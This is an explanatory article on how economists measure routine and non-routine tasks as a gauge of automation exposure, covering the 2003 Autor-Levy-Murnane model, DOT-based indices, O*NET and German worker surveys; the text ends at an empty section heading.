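# Routine and non-routine tasks as a measure of automation exposure, and how workers' own reports test it

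## Tasks, routine work and automation exposure: the basic terms

Automation exposure is the degree to which a technology could do, or help with, the tasks of a job. Since the early 2000s economists have estimated it mostly by how much of the job is routine, by which they mean that it follows rules somebody could write down for a machine. The idea goes back to a 2003 study by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, who argued that computers replace people in routine tasks and make them more productive at the rest. Other researchers have since used it to explain why clerical and factory work shrank as a share of employment in rich countries, and to forecast which jobs would shrink next. Much of the evidence comes from workers, who tell survey interviewers how often they repeat the same short task or face a hard problem.

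### Jobs, tasks and skills

A job is the work one person does for an employer, and an occupation is a class of similar jobs that share a code in official statistics. Autor (2013), in *The “task approach” to labor markets*, defined a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and a skill as a worker's stock of capabilities for doing tasks. The difference matters because machines take over tasks, not skills. For example, adding up a bundle of checks is a task that uses the skill of arithmetic. If a computer takes over the adding, the clerk who did it still has that skill but fewer tasks to use it on.

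The Boston Fed's *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002) studied check processing at Cabot Bank, then one of the 20 biggest banks in the United States. In 1994 Cabot brought in systems that photographed checks and read the amounts on them. Until then, a clerk called a "proof machine operator" did five tasks with each package of several hundred checks from a customer such as a supermarket.

| Task | Could someone write down the rules? | After the new systems arrived |
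|---|---|---|
| Take out paper clips and staples | No | People still did it, as a separate job at $9.51 an hour |
| Turn all the checks to face the same way | No | Part of that same job |
| Read each amount and key it in | Partly | Software read about 57% of amounts by 1999; keyers typed the rest |
| Add the amounts and compare the sum with the deposit slip | Yes | The computer did it |
| Find out why a sum is wrong | No | "Image balancers" did it on screen, at about $11 an hour |

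So one job became several, and the software took over only some of the original tasks. The technology also did not determine how the remaining tasks would be combined into new jobs. Upstairs, in the department for problem checks, Cabot's managers made jobs broader. Each clerk there had handled one kind of problem, such as stop-payment orders, but under the new plan a single clerk dealt with every problem on a given account. Jobs on the other floor had become narrower, even though both floors were in the same bank and used the same imaging system.

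### What economists mean by routine

In the 2003 study, a routine task is one that a worker can accomplish "by following explicit rules". It can be mental, like bookkeeping, or physical, like fitting the same part on an assembly line. A task is non-routine when nobody can fully write down its rules, either because the problem is open-ended, as with legal research or managing people, or because people do the task well without knowing how. The Boston Fed article quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi on the second reason: "We do not know how to do many of the things we do."

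In everyday speech "routine" suggests repetitive, boring or easy work, and none of these is what economists mean:

- Repetitive but non-routine: a courier drives all day, every day, yet no one can list the rules for getting a van through traffic.
- Boring but non-routine: mopping a floor is dull, but it takes eyesight and constant small adjustments to whatever happens to be in the way.
- Easy but non-routine: most adults can pull staples out of checks with no training at all, and Cabot could not automate it.

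A task can also be routine in the technical sense even if people find it difficult or rarely do it. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers is hard for nearly everyone, but it was among the first things computers did well. A bank teller may work out the charge on some unusual account only twice a year, but the task is routine because the formula is fixed. This causes problems for surveys, since respondents will usually have the everyday sense of "routine" in mind.

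Which tasks a machine can do also changes over time. Reading handwritten amounts was a job for people until recognition software became good enough to do some of it. The Boston Fed article assumed that commercial computers need a complete set of if-then instructions, and it mentioned neural networks in passing as an exception. Neural networks learn from examples, so nobody has to write out the rules first, and the AI language models of the 2020s are built on them. In 2002, the tasks a machine could do were nearly the same as the tasks whose rules could be written down, but this is no longer true.

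Whether a task is automated also depends on cost. Autor's example is the carmaker Nissan, which used many robots in its Japanese plants and far fewer in India, where wages were about a tenth as high. Robots could do the same work in both countries, but in India workers were cheaper than robots.

### Why exposure does not by itself mean job loss

AI exposure scores usually start from individual tasks. In the most widely used set, which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues first released in 2023, a task counts as exposed if a tool based on a language model would at least halve the time it takes with no loss of quality. By that standard, 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) stress that these scores measure technical feasibility for one generation of models. They cite a replication in which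 three newer models applied the same rubric and assigned average exposures that differed 3.6-fold.

*Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) distinguishes exposure from displacement, actual adoption and wage forecasts. Writers often conflate two meanings of "displacement". A machine can displace labor from a task, as the computer did with the adding at Cabot, or a worker can lose a job. Most of the disagreement is about the step from the loss of a task to the loss of a job.

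Economists usually reason about that step with the task model, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed in its current form. Making any product requires many tasks, and each task goes to whichever worker or machine can do it most cheaply. Automation then sets off three effects:

1. Displacement. Machines take over some tasks, so there is less for the affected workers to do.
2. Productivity. Production gets cheaper, people buy more, and demand rises for the tasks that still need workers.
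3. New tasks. Work appears that did not exist before, such as maintaining the machines, and employers give it to people first because people can improvise.

Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, give an equation for wages that brings the three together. With a group's own productivity held fixed at 1, its wage is

w = (y × Γ / ℓ)^(1/λ)

Here y is total output, ℓ is the number of workers in the group, and Γ (gamma) is the group's task share, roughly the weight of its tasks in production. The exponent depends on λ (lambda), which measures how easily one task can replace another. Displacement lowers Γ, the productivity effect raises y, and new tasks raise Γ again. If machines take a tenth of a group's task share, its wage falls unless output grows by about 11%, because 0.9 × 1.11 is roughly 1. The group's wage can therefore rise or fall, and an exposure score contains information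 about Γ at most.

This basic version also assumes that everyone who wants work finds it, so the whole adjustment falls on pay. In practice, hours of work change too. Comparing 500 groups of US workers between 1980 and 2016, Acemoglu and his coauthors estimated that when a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wages fell 12% relative to other groups and its hours per person fell 8.2%. A 10% gain in new tasks went with 8.5% higher relative wages and 26% more hours. Because the wage figures are relative, they leave out any gain that automation brought to all groups alike, so they cannot show by themselves whether the groups that lost tasks ended up poorer than they would have been without automation.

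Bank tellers are the standard example of a job exposed to automation. Cash machines took over much of the counting and paying out, so each branch needed fewer tellers. But branches also became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them, so total US teller employment stayed broadly stable from 1980 to 2010 (Fortune, 2026). The economist James Bessen pieced the teller numbers together from scattered sources, and Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) helped spread the finding. Since 2010, teller employment has dropped by nearly 30%, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*, which points to digital banking and mobile apps. Tellers' core tasks were exposed in both periods. The outcomes probably differed because cheaper branches brought in more business in the 1980s, whereas customers with a banking app have little reason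 to visit a branch.

How exposure is spread across a job's tasks also matters. Two jobs can both score 50% if a machine could do half of every task in one, and half the tasks completely but none of the rest in the other. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) measures this spread as the variance of exposure across a role's tasks. When exposure is concentrated in a few tasks, the worker can hand those over and spend more time on the others. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) also objects to simple averages, because tasks often form chains in which one step that still needs a person can delay all the automated ones.

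### Where task data come from

Researchers have three main sources of information about job tasks. The oldest is expert description, in which job analysts record what an occupation involves and rate it. The US Department of Labor published such ratings in its *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* from 1939 and last revised them in 1991.

The dictionary's successor, O*NET, relies largely on workers' reports. The Department of Labor draws a random sample of businesses and asks workers there in the occupations it wants to cover to fill in standard questionnaires, on paper or online. It covers about 200 occupations a year. The current release has task ratings for 911, so updating them all at that pace would take more than four years, and some ratings are always several years old. O*NET's *Task Statements* file lists 18,838 tasks, each tied to exactly one occupation. A task counts as "core" if at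 least 67% of respondents call it relevant to their job and its average importance is 3 or more on a scale from 1 to 5. O*NET also lists analysts, occupational experts, job postings and machine learning among its sources.

Researchers receive a summary of the answers for each occupation, not the individual answers. For each rated task, O*NET's *Task Ratings* file gives figures on three scales: how important the task is, how relevant it is, and what percentage of respondents chose each answer on how often they do it. O*NET is therefore an occupation-level measure, and everyone with the same occupation code gets the same score. A clerk at Cabot who only processed stop-payment orders and a clerk who ran whole accounts could easily share a code, though their daily work had little in common.

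Surveys of individual workers avoid this problem. Germany has run them since 1979, and the OECD's adult skills survey, PIAAC, asks people in many countries what they do at work. Because the answers are recorded for each person, researchers can build a measure that varies among workers in the same occupation and compare it with each worker's pay and education. This measure is noisier than an average over many respondents, which partly cancels individual misreadings and exaggerations.

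### How often, how long, how important

Surveys can measure how often workers do a task, how much of their time it takes, or how important it is to their job, and O*NET's questionnaires use all three measures. In O*NET's profile of bank tellers, 88% said they used the telephone "every day", 70% said they made repetitive motions "continually or almost continually", and 76% said that repeating the same tasks was "extremely important" to the job.

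These answers measure different things. For individual tasks, O*NET's *Task Categories* file sets out seven frequencies, from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". A teller who checks a signature every hour might spend ten minutes a day on it, while a monthly report could take two full days. Frequency is therefore a poor guide to time share, the fraction of working time a task takes up, and researchers who want hours have to make their own assumptions to convert it. Importance is an even weaker guide to time, since a bank would not want to go without checking that the vault balances, even though the check may take only a few minutes.

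None of these questions is about whether the rules for doing a task could be written down. Tellers who say that repetition is extremely important are reporting only that their work is repetitive. A researcher who treats their answer as a measure of routine work is adding the assumption that repetitive work follows rules someone could write down.

### What a test of the routine measure needs

A study testing whether routine work predicts which workers lose out to machines needs a measure of their tasks from before the technology arrived. A survey at Cabot in 1998 would have found image balancers tracking down errors on screen and keying almost nothing. Their work would have looked non-routine because software was already doing the routine part.

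The study also needs a measure of the technology itself, since other things change at the same time. Autor points out that tasks with clear rules are easy to send abroad as well as to automate, so routine jobs can disappear from a country without a machine replacing anyone. Reorganization can also eliminate jobs. Cabot's upstairs department went from 650 staff to 470, but 120 of those 180 positions were lost when managers reorganized the work, before the new imaging system was running.

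The effect a researcher finds can also depend on which outcome is measured. Downstairs, the number of workers Cabot needed per million checks fell from 67 to 53, about a fifth. The bank laid nobody off there because acquisitions kept bringing in more checks, and upstairs it cut jobs by not replacing people who left. A researcher counting layoffs would therefore have found no effect, while one counting jobs for high school graduates would have found a large effect, since these graduates held almost all of the 180 positions lost upstairs.

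Even a study with all three parts can be hard to interpret. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) combines an index of AI hiring by country, an exposure score for nine broad occupational groups, and employment growth as the outcome. When AI hiring in a country was higher, employment in the more exposed groups grew more slowly relative to the others, as would be expected if AI were displacing workers. Yet over the whole period, employment grew faster in the more exposed groups. Exposure scores are also highest for office and other mental work, where employment responds differently to booms and recessions, so the business cycle may explain part of the slower growth.

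## The first measure of routine work, from US job descriptions

American industries that adopted computers quickly also tended to hire more college graduates. Economists called this "skill-biased technical change", but Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, agreed with critics that the phrase names the correlation without explaining it. They wanted to know what computers do that makes educated workers more valuable to employers.

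They hypothesized that computers replace workers in routine tasks and make workers more productive at problem-solving and complex communication. A lawyer who can search a full database of cases does better legal research, so easier searching makes the lawyer's own part of the work more valuable.

From this they predicted that computers would replace people on a large scale in record-keeping, calculation, sorting and repetitive assembly, and would help people with medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling and managing. They expected little replacement or help in cleaning and truck driving. A machine did not have to copy everything a person did. Cash machines succeeded even though they could not check a signature or chat while counting out the money.

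### What a falling computer price does in the model

Autor and colleagues wrote the hypothesis as a production function, an equation that gives total output for any mix of inputs:

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

Q is output, R is routine labor, C is computer capital and N is non-routine labor. The exponent β (beta) lies between 0 and 1 and gives the weight of non-routine work. R and C are added together, which makes them perfect substitutes, so a unit of computer capital can replace a unit of routine labor. Non-routine labor multiplies that sum, so each unit of it produces more when there is more routine input, whether from people or machines.

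The only thing that changes from outside is the price of computer capital, ρ (rho), which falls. The rest follows in four steps.

1. The routine wage falls by the same proportion. No employer will pay more for a unit of routine labor than for the computer capital that does the same thing, so the routine wage equals ρ.
2. Firms use more routine input. Let θ (theta) be the ratio of routine to non-routine input, (R + C)/N. Firms add routine input until the last unit is worth just what it costs, which gives θ = ((1−β)/ρ)^(1/β). This rises as ρ falls.
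3. The non-routine wage rises, because it equals β × θ^(1−β).
4. Some workers switch. Everyone can do both kinds of work, in differing amounts, and chooses the one that pays better. Since people are leaving routine work, all the extra routine input has to come from computers.

For example, if β = 0.5 and the computer price halves from 0.50 to 0.25, the routine wage also falls from 0.50 to 0.25, θ rises from 1 to 4, and the non-routine wage doubles from 0.50 to 1.00. A worker who can do either one unit of routine work a day or 0.8 units of non-routine work then switches to non-routine work, and their pay rises from 0.50 to 0.80. A second worker, who can do one unit of routine work but only 0.3 units of non-routine work, also switches, but their pay falls from 0.50 to 0.30.

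The model assumes that everyone works, since each person supplies one unit of labor and chooses only where, so it can't show whether routine workers lose their jobs. Later researchers studied that question by following individuals. The first step also holds only once computers are cheap enough to compete with people, which they probably weren't before the computer era.

The model is hard to test on the economy as a whole, because every industry faces the same computer price and there is only one national trend to examine. Autor and colleagues therefore compared industries. If the model is right, industries that began with more routine work should buy more computers as the price falls, and should then shift their workers further toward non-routine tasks. The same should hold for occupations.

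### Five ratings from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles

The researchers measured tasks using the Labor Department's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* (DOT). Government examiners had visited workplaces and rated more than 12,000 narrowly defined occupations on 44 characteristics. None of these was called "routine", so the researchers read the definitions and the examiners' handbook and picked five ratings to stand for five kinds of task.

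| Kind of task | DOT rating | What the examiners rated | An example from their handbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-routine analytic | GED-MATH | Mathematics the job requires | Analyzing the aerodynamics of aircraft designs |
| Non-routine interactive | DCP | Responsibility for directing, controlling or planning | Commanding a fishing crew |
| Routine cognitive | STS | Working precisely to set limits, tolerances or standards | Operating a billing machine |
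| Routine manual | FINGDEX | Handling small objects quickly or accurately | Attaching hands to watch faces |
| Non-routine manual | EYEHAND | Moving hands and feet together in response to what one sees | Driving a bus |

Some of these choices are easier to defend than others. When a job consists of meeting a standard, someone has already specified the right result, which is at least close to having a rule. Driving a bus fits the idea of a non-routine manual task well because it takes constant adjustment to traffic. Finger dexterity is less closely related to rules because the rating is about a person's hands, though it is common in assembly and packing jobs, many of which were routine.

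The ratings have no natural unit, so a score of 4 does not mean twice as much as a score of 2. The researchers therefore converted them to percentiles of the 1960 workforce, with the 1960 average set at 50. They attached the scores to census occupations and tracked how many people worked in each. If the average for routine cognitive tasks falls to 44, the typical worker has a job that would have been at the 44th percentile for those tasks in 1960.

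### Results for 1960 to 1998

Both routine averages rose during the 1960s. Between 1970 and 1998, the routine cognitive average fell by 8.7 percentile points and the routine manual average by 4.3, while the non-routine analytic average rose by 6.8 and the non-routine interactive average by 11.5. These figures use each occupation's 1977 rating throughout, so the changes come entirely from shifts in which occupations people worked in.

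Nearly three quarters of the fall in routine cognitive work in the 1990s took place within industries, so a shift from factories to services cannot explain most of it. Industries with more routine work in 1960 later adopted more computers, as the model implies. An industry with a routine share 10 percentage points higher than another's in 1960 ranked about 19 percentile points higher in computer use by 1997. The relationship is clear on average, but the 1960 routine share accounts for only a tenth of the variation in computer use across the 140 industries.

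Autor and colleagues then checked whether the industries that computerized fastest were the ones that moved away from routine tasks. In the 1990s they were, and computer adoption accounted for all of the average decline in routine tasks within industries. In the 1960s, when few workplaces had a computer, the researchers found no significant relationship for any of the tasks. The 1960s result is the most persuasive part of the study, because if these industries had already been moving away from routine work for some other reason, the relationship should have appeared then too. The evidence is weaker for routine manual work, where the link was statistically significant only in the 1990s, though it became stronger when the researchers replaced survey data on computer use with each decade's actual spending on computers.

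In industries that computerized quickly, workers who had finished high school but not college also moved toward non-routine occupations, so hiring more college graduates doesn't fully explain the shift. The estimates for high school dropouts and college graduates pointed the same way but were too imprecise to be strong evidence. Separate analyses of men and women showed similar patterns, which makes it unlikely that women's entry into the workforce was the main cause.

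"The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" compared the 1977 ratings with those in the 1991 revision to see whether occupations had changed. Secretaries are one example. In 1976 the Labor Department's career handbook described them as people who type, take shorthand and deal with callers. By 2000 it described them as training new staff and doing research on the internet. Across 470 occupations, those where computer use grew faster lost more routine cognitive content and gained more non-routine analytic and interactive content. Changes in routine manual content showed no relationship with the growth in computer use.

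Finally, the researchers estimated how much of the growing demand for college graduates these changes in tasks could explain. They calculated how many graduates an industry or occupation with given task scores usually employs, used the change in scores to predict the change in demand, and compared that prediction with a standard estimate based on pay and employment. In the published 2003 article, Autor and colleagues put the share explained at 60% for 1970 to 1998, and task changes within occupations accounted for almost half of that. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2001) had put it at 30 to 40%.

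The figure depends heavily on changes within occupations. In the June 2003 manuscript of the article, shifts between occupations explained only 20 to 25% of the demand growth from 1970 to 1998. For 1980 to 1998, with changes within occupations included, the share was 60 to 90%. The estimates of those changes come from a single comparison of two editions of the DOT. The calculation also treats computer adoption as an outside cause, although in the model firms choose their computers and workers together. Autor and colleagues called the calculation "primarily illustrative", and the 60% is best read as a sign that the effect could be large.

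### The routine task intensity index

Five scores are awkward for a researcher who only wants to rank occupations by how routine they are. In 2013 David Autor and David Dorn reduced them to one. They averaged the ratings for set limits and finger dexterity into a routine score, averaged mathematics and planning into an "abstract" score, and kept eye-hand-foot coordination as the manual score. Routine task intensity (RTI) is then

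RTI = ln(routine) − ln(manual) − ln(abstract)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Subtracting logarithms amounts to dividing, so this is the same as ln(routine ÷ (manual × abstract)). The index is high when an occupation has much routine content relative to both of the other kinds. Here it is for two invented occupations, rated from 1 to 10:

| | Label clerk | Site foreman |
|---|---|---|
| Set limits, finger dexterity | 8, 6 | 3, 3 |
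| Routine score (average) | 7 | 3 |
| Manual score | 1 | 3 |
| Mathematics, planning | 3, 1 | 5, 9 |
| Abstract score (average) | 2 | 7 |
| RTI | ln 7 − ln 1 − ln 2 = 1.25 | ln 3 − ln 3 − ln 7 = −1.95 |

The clerk's job is much more routine than the foreman's, as expected. But if an examiner notices that the clerk sometimes carries boxes and raises the manual score from 1 to 2, RTI drops from 1.25 to 0.56, the same drop that halving the routine score would cause. Small changes to low scores have this much influence because a logarithm responds to proportions, and going from 1 to 2 is a doubling.

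RTI also depends on the overall level of the ratings. An occupation that scores 2 on all three has an RTI of −0.69, and one that scores 4 on all three has an RTI of −1.39, although their mix of tasks is the same. RTI is therefore safer for putting occupations in a rough order than for judging how much more routine one is than another.

### The shrinking share of middle-wage jobs

Job polarization means that employment grows in high-paid and low-paid occupations while the middle shrinks. Routine task intensity (RTI) offers an explanation because it is high in the middle and low at both ends. Clerks and machine operators earn middling wages and do a lot of routine work. Managers and engineers score low because they do a lot of abstract work, and cleaners because they do a lot of manual work. If computers take over routine tasks, employment in middle-paid occupations should fall relative to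 both ends.

Autor and Dorn tested this by comparing local US labor markets. Areas that had specialized in routine occupations adopted information technology faster, and more of their less-educated workers moved into service jobs. This goes beyond the 2003 model, which covered only routine and non-routine cognitive work and did not explain why low-paid manual jobs would grow.

In *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*, Autor and Price (2013) extended the original series to 2009. They also recalculated the earlier years, so some values differ slightly from those published in 2003.

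| Average score (1960 = 50) | 1970 | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-routine analytic | 51.5 | 57.5 | 60.8 | 64.2 | 63.9 |
| Non-routine interactive | 49.9 | 57.9 | 62.4 | 66.4 | 66.7 |
| Routine cognitive | 53.2 | 51.2 | 46.9 | 42.6 | 39.5 |
| Routine manual | 55.3 | 54.9 | 52.6 | 47.6 | 45.2 |
| Non-routine manual | 47.0 | 45.2 | 43.0 | 42.5 | 43.1 |

Routine work kept declining at about the same pace as before, and women accounted for much of the decline. Their routine cognitive score fell by 20 points between 1980 and 2009, compared with 7 for men, and by 2009 they were doing less routine cognitive work than men.

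Autor and Price also regarded the upturn in non-routine manual work after 2000 as strong confirmation of the original framework, but the evidence seems weaker than that. The score rose by only 0.6 points over nine years, and it was lower in 2009 than in 2006. The 2003 study also explicitly made no prediction for this kind of task, and treated its earlier decline as evidence neither for nor against the model.

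Non-routine analytic and interactive work, at the top of the skill range, unexpectedly stopped growing around 2000. It should have kept growing if computers were still getting cheaper and still made such work more valuable. Deming (2015) also noted that high-paying occupations had seen little or no employment growth since 2000, although the routine account implies rising demand for highly skilled workers. Paul Beaudry, David Green and Benjamin Sand went further and argued that the demand for skill had begun to fall.

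Economists also disagree about why middle-skill jobs declined. Lee and Shin's *Horizontal and Vertical Polarization* attributes much of the change in US occupations over 35 years to faster productivity growth in middle-skill tasks. The paper suggests that productivity may have grown faster because those tasks are routine, but the rest of its argument does not depend on this. Offshoring, which also favors tasks with clear rules, is another possible cause of the decline. A high RTI in a shrinking occupation is consistent with all of these explanations, so RTI alone cannot show which is correct. The evidence for the computer explanation comes from the comparisons that measured computer adoption directly.

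### Objections to the measure

Haslberger (2023), in *Rethinking the measurement of occupational task content*, argues that the DOT ratings don't capture what economists mean by routine. Musicians and artisans need very dexterous fingers, but that doesn't make their work routine. Haslberger suspects that the 2003 team started with occupations they already believed were routine and chose ratings to match. The criticism that the ratings barely measure repetition is less serious, because a task can be routine without being repetitive. Still, the 2003 article described routine tasks as "methodical repetition of an unwavering procedure", so readers could reasonably expect the ratings to measure repetition.

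Autor and colleagues had anticipated the objection that their choice of ratings was arbitrary. They combined each chosen rating with three plausible alternatives, using principal components analysis, a method that extracts what several measures have in common, and ran the industry comparison again. One of the alternatives was REPCON, the DOT's own rating for repetitive work. The results were mostly similar. For routine manual work they were stronger than before, with significant effects in all three decades from the 1970s, so the findings do not depend on finger dexterity alone. But the researchers conceded that "variable choice does matter". The combined routine cognitive measure gave weaker results, significant only in the 1990s, and the combined interactive measure was already linked to computerization in the 1960s, too early for computers to be the cause.

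This check answers the concern that they picked the five ratings that happened to work. It does not show that any DOT rating measures whether someone could write down the rules for a task, since the alternatives to finger dexterity were mostly other physical aptitudes. Mihaylov and Tijdens (2019) measured the same five categories more directly, using 3,264 descriptions of specific tasks to cover 427 occupations.

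The job descriptions are also old. Autor and Price assigned workers in 2009 the scores that examiners had published in 1977, when secretaries still took shorthand. Much of this literature ranks office clerks as the most routine occupation, but they ranked near the middle when Haslberger rebuilt the measure using European workers' answers from 2000 to 2015. His index uses different questions as well as newer data, so the descriptions' age may not explain the whole difference.

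Old scores are useful for predicting which jobs computers will change, because they date from before most of the change, but their age is a drawback for describing work as it is now. The 2003 team did measure change by comparing the 1977 and 1991 editions. They probably understated it, because they assumed no change in any occupation the examiners had not revised. Their comparison also ends in 1991, and Atalay, Phongthiengtham and Sotelo (2017) could still write that the evidence showed little about whether the content of occupations had changed.

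A series that holds each occupation's score fixed misses changes in tasks within occupations, and later studies suggest that these changes are substantial. Consoli, Marin and colleagues, in *Routinization, within-occupation task changes and long-run employment dynamics*, joined the DOT to O*NET and found that changes within occupations made up a third of the decline in routine work between 1980 and 2010. The share is larger in German workers' own accounts of their tasks. In Europe, employment may have shifted away from routine occupations while work within occupations became more routine, according to *Fewer routine jobs but more routine work*, a report from Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions.

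The 2003 study also gave people in the same occupation the same score, except that men and women could have different scores because they tended to hold different jobs within it. Storm's *On the measurement of tasks* used German survey and expert data to examine the bias this can cause. For example, the better-educated clerks in an office may solve problems while the others enter data. If all clerks share one score, a researcher will attribute pay differences to education when they really come from the tasks.

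This matters less for comparing whole industries and occupations, as Autor and colleagues originally did, because many individual differences average out. They also had no US data on individual workers' tasks over such a long period. They accepted that a survey designed for the purpose would be a more complete test, and pointed to new research by the economist Alexandra Spitz, whose German data had much more detail on what people did at work.

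## German workers' lists of what they do

The German data come from a series of surveys that began in 1979. Interviewers give workers a list of activities, such as repairing, bookkeeping or advising customers, and the workers pick the ones they do. The first five waves each covered 20,000 people or more. Researchers can compare the waves to see how the work in an occupation has changed, which the two editions of the US job dictionary showed only roughly.

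Germany's Federal Institute for Vocational Education and Training (BIBB) ran the early waves of the survey with a labor market research institute, the IAB, and the later ones with the Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (BAuA). Researchers therefore call them the BIBB/IAB and BIBB/BAuA surveys.

### How the questions changed

In *Changes in workplace tasks in Germany*, Rohrbach-Schmidt and Tiemann (2013) compared the first five questionnaires and found that nearly everything about the task questions had changed.

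| Wave | Interview | What workers had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | In person, on paper | Mark every task that had come up recently in their job |
| 1985/86 and 1991/92 | In person, on paper | Pick from a list every task that belonged to their job |
| 1998/99 | In person, on a computer | Choose "frequently", "seldom" or "never" for each task |
| 2005/06 | By telephone | Choose "frequently", "sometimes" or "never" for each task |

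The list also shrank, from as many as 121 activities in 1979 to 13 in 1998/99. The 1979 list had more than 30 separate items for making things, including "spinning, weaving, knitting". By 2006 a single item, manufacturing goods, had replaced them all.

Some of the resulting jumps are hard to believe. The share of workers who said they advise or consult rose from 17% in 1991/92 to 54% in 1998/99, and the share who said they store or transport goods rose from 18% in 1985/86 to 46% in 1991/92. Rohrbach-Schmidt and Tiemann attribute most such jumps to the public debate about services in the 1990s and to reorganization in industry. But the share of workers giving advice seems unlikely to have tripled in seven years, and the new list and answer choices probably explain much of the increase.

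These questions derive from a 1969 census survey, and officials wanted them to describe occupations and place job seekers. Nobody designed them to measure routine work, so researchers have to decide afterwards which activities are routine.

### Two ways to score the same answers

Alexandra Spitz, who later published as Spitz-Oener, sorted the activities into the five categories of the 2003 US study. Routine cognitive activities were calculating, bookkeeping, correcting texts or data, and measuring. Routine manual activities were operating or controlling machines and equipping them. In Spitz-Oener (2006), *Technical change, job tasks, and rising educational demands*, a worker's score in a category is

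score = 100 × (activities in the category that the worker reports) ÷ (all activities in the category on the list)

Other researchers divide by all the activities the worker reports, in any category. Antonczyk and coauthors introduced this version in 2009. Here are both scores for an invented machine operator, who reports 6 activities from a list of 18:

| Category | On the list | Reported | Share of the list | Share of own activities |
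|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-routine analytic | 4 | 1 | 25 | 17 |
| Non-routine interactive | 5 | 1 | 20 | 17 |
| Routine cognitive | 4 | 2 | 50 | 33 |
| Routine manual | 2 | 2 | 100 | 33 |
| Non-routine manual | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the operator's employer adds planning shifts, advising customers and repairing machines to the job. The operator still does the same four routine activities, so Spitz-Oener's scores for the two routine categories stay at 50 and 100. But the operator now reports nine activities instead of six, so each routine category's share of them drops from 33% to 22%. A researcher would find no change in routine work with Spitz-Oener's score and a fall of a third with the other. Both results are correct, because the operator does as many routine activities as before but they make up a smaller part of the job.

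Spitz-Oener's score is also hard to compare across categories, because one extra activity adds 50 points in a category with two items but only 20 in a category with five. Neither version measures hours.

### Task change within occupations

Spitz-Oener found that West German occupations required more complex skills in the late 1990s than in 1979, and that the change was greatest in the occupations that computerized fastest. Work had moved toward analytic and interactive activities and away from both kinds of routine activity. According to the article, these changes account for about 36% of the recent rise in workers' education, compared with around 50% in the working paper, *Are Skill Requirements in the Workplace Rising?* (Spitz-Oener 2004).

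The working paper also compared workers within the same occupation who had similar education and, separately, those who were of similar age. The link with computers held in both comparisons, so the arrival of young graduates who use computers and have different duties can't fully explain it.

Computers may still have gone to people whose jobs were changing anyway. John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke had raised a similar problem about pay when they found, in earlier waves of the same surveys, that workers who used pencils also earned more, though pencils were presumably not the reason. Spitz-Oener repeated the test with the 1998/99 wave. Pencil users no longer had a pay advantage, but computer users still did, and only computer users had shifted strongly toward analytic and interactive tasks. This makes it less likely that computer use is just a sign of office work, but employers may still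 have given computers to their most adaptable staff.

### Which activities count as routine

The evidence for a decline in routine work is weaker than the evidence for growth in analytic and interactive work. Rohrbach-Schmidt and Tiemann tried to make the five waves comparable. They combined the activities into 22 broader ones, kept to West German workers, and counted only tasks done "frequently" in the later waves. Then they applied Spitz-Oener's formula to 118,105 people, sorting activities into categories as earlier researchers had. These are the average scores for the whole workforce:

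| Category | 1979 | 1985/86 | 1991/92 | 1998/99 | 2005/06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-routine analytic | 7.8 | 14.5 | 19.0 | 33.2 | 40.2 |
| Non-routine interactive | 11.9 | 17.4 | 18.0 | 26.3 | 28.5 |
| Routine cognitive | 24.6 | 28.6 | 28.8 | 33.9 | 43.9 |
| Routine manual | 22.6 | 20.9 | 28.8 | 18.8 | 22.8 |
| Non-routine manual | 7.2 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 12.2 | 16.2 |

The activities counted as routine cognitive work changed between waves, which affects the category's apparent growth of more than three quarters. The theory predicts that it should have shrunk. In 1979 the category covered writing, calculating and measuring. The next two waves left out measuring, and from 1998/99 measuring was the only activity left. The 43.9 for 2005/06 is just the percentage of workers who frequently measure, test or check quality. The 1991/92 peak in routine manual work likewise comes from the sudden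 jump in storing and transporting.

Antonczyk and coauthors had the same problem when they followed Spitz-Oener's method as closely as they could for 1999 to 2006. They found that routine cognitive work rose and non-routine manual work fell sharply, the reverse of the earlier trends.

Even with identical questions, researchers could disagree about where an activity belongs. Calculating is usually classed as routine, but the mathematics rating that the 2003 US study used for *non-routine* analytic work includes adding two-digit numbers. Rohrbach-Schmidt and Tiemann therefore compared three ways of sorting the activities:

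- Following earlier studies, which put measuring under routine cognitive work.
- Factor analysis, a statistical method that groups activities which the same people tend to report. It put measuring under routine manual work, and it put computer programming and applying the law in the same group as clerical work.
- Checking each activity against other answers about the job. By this method measuring was non-routine.

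For the last method they built a separate routine score from four questions: whether someone prescribes the work in every detail, whether the same work cycle repeats in every detail, whether the worker faces new problems, and whether the worker tries out new things. People who reported writing, calculating or measuring, which are supposedly routine activities, had jobs that scored as less routine. Operating machines and manufacturing, the supposedly routine manual activities, each explained less than 1% of the differences in the score, while investigating, a non-routine activity, explained about 10%.

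This is strong evidence that the "routine" items fail to identify routine jobs, but it doesn't show that calculating is a non-routine task. The four questions are about the whole job, whereas the economists' definition applies to each task separately. An accountant, for example, may calculate by fixed formulas all day and still meet new problems with every client.

Analytic work rose under all three ways of sorting, and routine cognitive work did not steadily decline under any of them. Rohrbach-Schmidt and Tiemann advise researchers either to concentrate on the growth of non-routine work or to measure routine directly, with questions like their four about how prescribed and repetitive a job is. Those questions were much the same in every wave, and the score from them fell between 1979 and 2006, as the theory predicts. This is some evidence that routine work declined, and it is better evidence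 than the lists of activities provide.

### American evidence from job ads and O*NET

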